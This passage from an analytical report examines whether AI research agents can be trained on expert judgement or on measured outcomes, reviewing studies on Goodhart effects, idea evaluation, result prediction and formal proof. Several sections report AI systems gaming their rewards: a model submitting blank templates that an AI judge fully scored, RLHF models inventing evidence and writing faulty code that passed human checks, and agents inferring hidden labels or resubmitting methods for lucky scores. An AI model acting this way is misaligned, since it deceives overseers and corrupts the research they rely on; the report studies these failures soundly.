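Suppose the judge's scores correlate with the true quality of proposals at 0.5, and both follow bell curves. An agent writes 100 proposals and runs the one with the highest score, which will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The proposal's expected quality is the correlation times that score, or about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

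The winner is therefore only half as good as it looks, and about 8% of the time it will be worse than the average proposal. Picking the top-scoring proposal is still much better than picking at random, and writing more proposals keeps helping. The top scorer out of 10,000 would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

The judge does become less informative near the top. Among the highest-scoring 1% of proposals, the correlation between score and quality would be only about 0.18, because their scores span a narrow range. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. They prove that when quality and the judge's errors follow bell curves, the correlation among the selected cases shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while their average quality keeps rising. The only other requirement is a positive correlation between score and quality across all proposals,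 which is guaranteed if quality varies more than the judge's errors do, even when those errors depend on quality.

### When more selection stops helping

The result is different if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one proposal in a thousand contains something that adds a huge, random amount to its score, regardless of its quality. Such a proposal will win whenever one is among the candidates, though its expected quality is only average.

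| Proposals written | Winner's quality, bell-curve errors | Winner's quality, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The flaw hardly matters with ten proposals, but with 10,000 it eliminates the whole benefit of having a judge. A developer who tested the judge on a few hundred proposals might never notice the flaw.

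Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If the judge's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected cases falls back to the average for all cases as selection gets stricter. If the errors are independent of quality and have light tails, the average quality of the selected cases rises without limit.

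Kwa and colleagues then checked two small open-weight reward models, the kind of learned judge that developers use to train chatbots. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked like bell curves, and a targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. This is mildly reassuring, but the reward models were general-purpose and dated from 2024 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

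Even when a judge's errors are light-tailed, optimizing against it can make results worse if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which results got worse as optimization continued. Light-tailed, independent errors could not have caused this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs the reward models overrated most also tended to be bad.

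This can cause trouble even when the judge is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very good and very bad cases perfectly but makes errors on middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 would then almost always belong to a middling case with a large positive error, because cases that are truly six standard deviations above the mean are extremely rare. However hard the agent optimizes, the expected quality of the top-scoring case levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but selection still favours the better of the middling cases.) Something similar could happen with research if experts can easily recognise hopeless and brilliant proposals but struggle to rank the rest.

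Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors coincide with low quality and optimization drives quality to its minimum. In their example, this happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, contrary to what the results for independent errors would suggest. The relationship between errors and quality can therefore matter more than how extreme the errors are.

More hopefully, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization remains useful, in the cases it examines, if value has a heavier tail than the errors. Research may well meet this condition, since the very uneven citation counts of NIH grants suggest that a few projects matter far more than the rest. But an expert who scores proposals from 1 to 5 cannot mark one as a hundred times better than another, so much of this advantage is lost before the judge is trained.

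### When training finds the judge's mistakes

In all these calculations, the judge misses errors in the agent's proposals only by chance. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it makes any high-scoring output more frequent, even one that was very rare at the start.

In *Debate as Reward* (2026), an AI judge scored a model's research ideas by comparing them with the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to submit a blank template, with placeholder text instead of an explanation and an answer. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave the template full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh. The team discovered the problem by reading outputs with perfect scores, and fixed it by changing the judge.

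Work that misleads people is harder to spot than a blank template. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. Training raised the share they approved by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, although the share that were correct barely rose. People also accepted wrong work more often, by 24 points for answers in one version of the experiment and 18 points for programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to run.

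These were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had little time. But the researchers who rated the TASTE proposals also had little time, and proposals have no answer key.

### Do highly rated AI ideas turn out well?

The best evidence on research ideas comes from two linked studies. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing either wrote ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas and slightly less feasible.

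In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea within it. Of these ideas, 24 came from an AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

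| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' initial lead was misleading, but not that the human ideas were better.

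Random errors in the first ratings probably don't explain the drop. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so ratings that were too high by luck should have balanced ratings that were too low. Either the first reviewers shared a tendency to overrate the AI ideas, or putting the ideas into practice hurt the AI ones more.

There is some evidence for the second explanation, but not much. People spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, but reviewers rated both groups' code equally well and found both equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas originally included studies with human raters, which had impressed the first reviewers, but the researchers replaced these studies with automatic tests. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

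The reviewers' comments suggest that they overrated ideas before the experiments. They often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it had barely beaten a simple alternative or needed far too much computing. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. A sample of 24 ideas is too small to establish that this negative correlation holds in general, but if it does, training an agent to write exciting proposals could make its research worse.

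The AI ideas were all about prompting techniques and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now several generations old. The gap arose even though nobody had trained the model on these reviewers' ratings. An agent trained to win their approval might show a larger gap.

No one seems to have repeated this with a newer model. The closest recent work is *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares economics papers by AI systems with papers by people. The AI papers scored 2.23 standard deviations lower on idea quality and 0.90 lower on execution. This suggests that choosing ideas is still the AI systems' weaker skill, but it doesn't show whether experts would have overrated the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

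### The undetected-errors argument

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply these worries to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some companies hope AI agents will do much of this research and help show that each new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

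The argument starts from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more advanced model, combining many uncertain results, and choosing which research directions deserve resources. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to catch. Later experiments would expose these errors in most sciences, but in alignment research, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

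**Is human judgement systematically flawed?** Bowkis and colleagues mainly cite episodes from the history of science, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. These cases show that whole fields can be wrong, but not how often. Peer review provides better evidence. Reviewers' judgements are very noisy and share some biases, but they also show some skill. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about one kind of alignment work. Much of that work consists of ordinary experiments, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. This objection is fair for single experiments but less convincing for the choice of research direction, where reviewers' record is much weaker.

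Training an agent on reviewers' approval almost has to raise the share of its errors that reviewers tend to miss, but this alone does no harm. Suppose 80 of an agent's papers contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training eliminates whatever they catch. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The share that are subtle has risen from 20% to 69%, but the total has fallen from 100 to 26, so the research has improved.

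Training makes matters worse only if it creates new subtle errors, or if people trust the work too much because it looks cleaner. Wen and colleagues' results show that training can create such errors. Bowkis and colleagues also cite more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But people caught those attempts, so they are evidence that models will try to cut corners, not that they can do so undetected.

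Corrective feedback may be missing for the final question of whether a very capable AI system is safe to release, since a failed test could be a catastrophe. Most research choices do provide it. If an agent pursues a poor idea, the experiment will usually disappoint, and the agent only wastes some computing. Developers can also test methods on weaker models, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They worry that methods tested this way may fail on systems more capable than people.

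Judgments of research taste get no feedback from ideas that agents never try. If agents learn to favour experiments that reviewers find persuasive, nobody may run the experiment that would have revealed a problem. The overall picture could then be wrong even if every published result is correct.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that evidence is weaker when it shares a hidden assumption. Ten papers might each support the claim that a model is safe, and each might have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a single judge would reward the same assumptions in all of them.

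### Thousands of agents with the same taste

Disagreement among human judges leads scientists to pursue a wider range of ideas. Suppose that an unusual but excellent proposal has a 20% chance of appealing to any one judge. If ten laboratories each rely on an independent judge, the chance that at least one pursues it is 89%. If all ten use the same judge, it is 20%. On average, two laboratories pursue the idea in both cases, but with a shared judge usually none do and occasionally all ten do, when one or two might have been enough.

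Independent judges will also back a wider variety of bad ideas. That tradeoff is worthwhile when ideas are cheap to test, but less so when testing them requires a particle accelerator.

AI systems already propose rather similar ideas, even without a common judge. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five models. They converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Using several models did not close the gap, since ideas from different models were only 0.570 apart. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study, produced the narrowest set, at 0.518.

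The AI ideas also stayed closer than later human papers did to the five papers each agent started from, although the agents had instructions to produce novel ideas. Some of the similarity may come from AI systems' uniform writing style, which can affect this kind of measure. A gap of 7.5% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much variety a field needs.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Part of this difference is probably due to the instructions, since the researchers told the models to look for gaps across the papers provided. Still, a learned judge that scored such ideas highly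 would reinforce a tendency that all nine models share.

Ideas can get better individually while becoming more alike as a group. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), consumers rated how likely they were to buy proposed products. AI-generated ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10%, but they were also more alike. Rewriting the human ideas in the AI system's style didn't meaningfully change their ratings, so writing style doesn't explain the AI ideas' lead. A company looking for one new product could reasonably use the AI ideas, but a scientific field that got all its ideas this way might improve its average project while leaving whole directions unexplored.

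### Can developers limit the damage?

Developers can collect fresh labels as the agent changes. If the agent finds a kind of proposal that the judge overrates, experts can rate some examples and the developers can retrain the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulation, using a model in place of the true preferences. The damage from optimization shrank with each round of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

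In that simulation, the fresh labels were always right. Real experts would still overrate proposals that exploit their own biases, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate as the models got better at winning approval. Fresh labels can therefore correct a learned judge where it mispredicts the experts, but not where the experts themselves are wrong.

Another approach is to optimize less. In the example with rare huge errors, stopping at about 100 proposals avoids most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the judge's scores keep rising after quality has started to fall. Someone has to carry out a sample of the proposals and check whether the results are still improving.

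Developers often limit optimization with a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour (measured by KL divergence). Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the judge's errors have heavy tails. A model can then raise its average score without limit while hardly changing, by very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. Capping the scores prevents this. Tong and colleagues' tournament in effect caps them, since no idea can do better than beat all its rivals. But a cap won't help a developer who runs the top-scoring proposal, unless so many proposals reach the cap that something else has to break the tie.

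The third option is to use several judges, and its value depends on how much of their error they share. In the example at the start of this section, a single judge raised the winner's expected quality to 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging ten judges with independent errors would raise it to 2.2. If all the judges share half of their error variance, ten would reach only about 1.5, and adding more judges, however many, would raise it by less than 0.1 in total.

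Learned judges probably share many of their errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models resisted exploitation better than single ones, especially when the models differed from the start of their training and not just in the final stage. But some exploits still worked because every model in the group rewarded them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems with a group of AI evaluators improved at first, but as training continued, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator.

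Two theoretical papers explain this pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging across judges protects against exploitation if the judges are unbiased, but warns that judges built from the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among judges reveals only the errors they don't share.

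A second judge may help more if it assesses something different from the first. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained idea generators to match the taste of particular researchers, some human and some AI. A separate model deducted points if an idea misrepresented earlier work, repeated it, or would be hard to test. When they removed this quality check from one generator, its ideas lost 69 of 76 comparisons against the full version's. When they removed the taste judge instead, its ideas lost 51 of 76. The AI model whose taste the generator had learned judged these comparisons, so the results don't show that the full version's ideas would make better research. Two doctoral students also compared ideas tailored to them with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older model, and preferred the tailored ones in 36 of 60 cases, which could be chance.

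*TIGER* also suggests that a company could make its agents less alike by giving different groups judges trained on different experts. Gu and colleagues trained a separate judge for each researcher, and the resulting generators differed noticeably. In all six comparisons among the AI researchers, the AI researcher preferred the generator trained on its own taste to one trained on another's. Judges trained on human ratings would probably add more variety than judges trained on AI ratings. Two of the three judges trained on AI ratings predicted the preferences of each other's AI researcher about 91% of the time, but the three predicted the two students' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time.

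## Can research outcomes replace human judgement as the target?

An expert who rates a proposal is guessing how the work will turn out, so a developer might do better to train an agent on actual outcomes. Citations are one measure of outcomes, but they take years to build up and reflect many of the same biases as reviewers' ratings. Some faster measures have produced impressive results, but they mostly replace judgement about how to reach a goal, and people still choose the goal.

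| Target | What it measures | How fast it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | A method's score on a fixed test | Minutes to days | Whether the test matters, and whether the gain carries over |
| Predicted performance | The score a method would probably get | Seconds to minutes | The same things, plus surprises |
| Hindsight | Whether another next step would have been better | When the work session ends | Steps nobody took, and the choice of problem |
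| Grades from people who studied the same question | The quality of a whole project | A week or more | Whatever those people misjudge |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a theorem is true | Once the formal proof is complete | Whether the theorem matters |

### Measured performance

On a crisp task, a developer can reward the result itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that worked this way on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

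(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A method that leaves the student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as training on correct labels gets 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked several times as many hours as two people can in a week, and they could invent their own methods while the people were adapting known ones. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, so a company could afford far more of their time than of an expert's.

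The agents don't seem to have needed much taste. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. This worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions and letting them form ideas as they experimented, because many ideas that sounded principled turned out to be ineffective. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether such agents need taste or just diversity. Diversity did matter, since agents that all started without a suggested direction soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

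Trying many ideas can replace choosing well only when each trial is quick. Here, a training run took less than two hours. A laboratory whose experiments each take a month could not make up for poor choices by testing many ideas.

The gains also carried over unevenly. On data the agents hadn't worked with, their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. Anthropic then tried one method, which had originally scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was half a point, small enough to be noise. Only one method was tested, so the weak result may have been due to bad luck or poor adaptation, but Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

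Goodhart's law applies to measured scores too. Some agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so they ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

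People chose both the problem and the score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because success has a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack.

### Do good starting ideas matter?

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested the value of human ideas more directly. Agents tried to fix ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a small model, and saw how it scored. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for sycophancy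 to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

The study also included 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every trial. The agents' result for each fault is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates how well their method works. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% can't be the best human result, because one of the human ideas closed more than half the gap.

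Chen and colleagues tested whether a good starting idea helps by comparing 30 new runs that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This does not show that human taste no longer matters for such work, because agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research. When the team removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29% to 21%, although this was a single run. In the main experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed one published approach, so the agents were already drawing on earlier researchers' choices. Agents that received a human idea could also drop it after a fair trial, and the starting point may matter little when agents can make so many quick attempts.

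The gains seem to be real, at least for these faults. The top-scoring method for each fault also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that optimised only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

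Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its choices closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the earlier one with Claude Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on small models because the same kind of simulated conversation served as both target and test.

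All ten faults had benchmarks because people had already noticed them and thought them worth measuring. A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark for the agents to optimize. Even a good score can leave researchers unsure what an agent has achieved. Arcadia Impact runs teams of agents that produce a couple of hundred findings in about 16 hours, and it scores each finding on a hidden test. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the organisation still finds it hard to judge a run from its scores, surveys of researchers or detailed transcripts. The organisation's best method so far is to copy an agent's conversation partway through and question the copy about its work.

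Training on measured results can also improve an agent's typical idea without improving its best one. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs the experiments. A search that built on the best results so far raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took only 2.1. When the team instead used the results as rewards for reinforcement learning, the average idea improved but the best did not, so the training would not have helped a company that runs only its best discovery. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

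### Predicted results

Running every experiment is often too expensive, so researchers have trained models to predict the results, using labels from experiments rather than expert verdicts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled each pair by which method had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without fine-tuning. A model got credit only if it picked the winner with the pair shown in both orders, so one that guessed at random but consistently would have scored 50%.

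The team also asked 25 researchers in language processing to predict the winners of 45 difficult pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, and the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is seven pairs, which could be chance. The experts' result is still striking, because experiments can check their judgement here. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

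In a published comparison, the paper's own method usually wins, so a model could score well just by recognising it. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared pairs won by the newer method with pairs won by the older one, though the system somewhat favoured longer descriptions. A better test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, including the AI-written ideas that researchers had spent about 100 hours each carrying out. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), which could be due to chance. Each pair set a new idea against an existing method, so a simple rule such as always picking the existing method might also have beaten 50%.

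A smaller model can learn the same skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards to build 11,488 pairs of research ideas. Its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choice reached 71.35%. The labels are less reliable than those in the 2025 study, because leaderboards compare methods from different papers and the winning team may have had more computing power.

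Leading models can now make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to eight machine-learning programs, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the correlation between predicted and actual score changes was 0.70. If score changes follow bell curves, its top-ranked idea would on average achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. The models showed no bias towards their own ideas, which matters for an agent that has to rank its own proposals.

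These figures probably overstate how well the models would choose from a real shortlist. The team had asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse, so that the results would vary widely. An agent trying to make progress would leave those ideas out, and the narrower range of results would lower the correlation. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's predictions correlated with results at 0.97 on spotting toxic comments but only 0.62 on identifying dog breeds. Every model underestimated large changes, so forecasts are least accurate for the breakthroughs that a laboratory most wants to find.

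Records of past experiments help a model predict how new experiments will rank more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models for *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. Without records, Claude Opus 5's ranking of new experiments correlated with the actual ranking at 0.51. With records from the same research setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. On one task, increasing the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

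The better predictions led to better research. When agents could run only 24 experiments, records from the same setting increased their best improvement by 15.8%, and records from other settings by 11.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn tactical taste from results. The main drawback is the compute needed to collect them. The 2,653 experiments averaged about 65 GPU-hours each, whereas the researchers who rated the TASTE proposals took about six minutes per proposal.

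A model that predicts results is still a learned judge, so an agent could learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers can find those mistakes by running some of the experiments, without relying on experts who may share them. But the model can predict only the score that someone has decided to measure. Even a correct prediction that one method will beat another on a benchmark doesn't show whether the benchmark is worth improving.

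### Hindsight

Much of a researcher's work has no score, but by the end of a session it may be clear which steps wasted time. Anthropic used this hindsight to test its models on sessions its researchers had with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which had information about how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

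These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done poorly. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and each independently finds the right next step 70% of the time. The model will have the better step in 70% of the moments when the researcher was wrong, and in none of the moments when the researcher was right. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every move were either strong or a detour, a model with these scores on the two sets of moments would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' moves were detours.

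The test is better at comparing models, since they were all tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably more than chance. Using hindsight as a target also takes little time, because every recorded session can supply new comparisons within hours. But each session shows only the results of what the researcher did. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the verdict on it is still an opinion, and a Claude judge may share Claude's preferences. Hindsight within a session also can't reveal that the researcher was working on the wrong problem.

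Researchers' stated plans are even easier to collect, but they are a risky target. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models their full set of 80 pairs of next steps, and the models chose the original authors' option, regardless of which option came first, 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. Simply picking the option whose text most resembled the project description would have matched the authors 80% of the time. An agent trained on such choices could learn to propose the most obvious extension of its latest work.

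### Unpublished projects

Some research questions have no score, and the people best able to judge an answer are those who have spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had such people judge an agent's work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a test they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

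They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had handled the engineering almost without help, and its first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early ideas. But it tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

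These are failures of tactical taste, which seems surprising given that Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and the tasks also differed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, every experiment returned a clear score that showed whether an approach was working. Here the agent had to decide whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too weak.

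AI reviewers gave the agent plenty of criticism, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognised good research could be used to train better agents. Their experiment can't show that the agent's reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

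The graders co-authored the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI system had written the papers, so they might have been harsh on a different approach. But bias is unlikely to explain the result, since both papers broke the conference's page limit and one had no figures in its main text. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. Nobody has published results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and two projects can't show how agents do on research in general.

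Grades of this kind are too slow and scarce to train on, and they are still human judgement, though from unusually well-informed people. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reduces one source of bias by having whoever wrote each open problem set the grading criteria as detailed questions. This makes it harder for graders to change their standards after seeing an answer they dislike. However, an excellent but unexpected answer may not fit the questions.

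### Proof

Mathematics has the most trustworthy outcome because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved only in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

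Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. The correctness of those proofs doesn't depend on human opinion, so an agent can train on this target without learning anyone's biases about what looks convincing. But Lean checks only the formal version of a problem, and someone has to make sure it means the same as the original. The papers without Lean proofs show why formal checking matters. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues", and within four days of the release the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

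But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important. An agent rewarded for the number of new theorems it proved could multiply random pairs of enormous numbers and prove that each product was correct. Every theorem would be true and probably new, but pointless. OpenAI's results matter because the model worked on problems that mathematicians already wanted to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release with a Lean proof for every result, likewise describes its problems as of substantial interest to their mathematical communities.

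People put a lot of work into such problems before any model is given them. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom built an online list of the problems left by Paul Erdős. Some of Erdős's statements were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. He hoped that solving the more obscure problems would leave a core of interesting and difficult ones. Deciding which version of a question is worth answering takes research taste, and a checker can assess the answer only after someone has made that decision.

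Ranking problems by importance also still depends on opinion. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sorts open problems into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians, especially its editorial board. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the October results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking. Those models learned which problems matter largely from mathematicians' writing, so their ranking probably repeats much of the same opinion. Checking proofs in Lean can't show which ranking is right where the two disagree.

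## What role should human judgement keep?

No outcome measure can show an agent which problems matter, so a laboratory still needs someone's opinion on that, but it can use expert opinion without training agents to maximise it. Research funders similarly depend on reviewers whose exact rankings they can't trust, and since 2013 some have tried to use reviewers' judgement more sparingly.

### Screening, then a lottery

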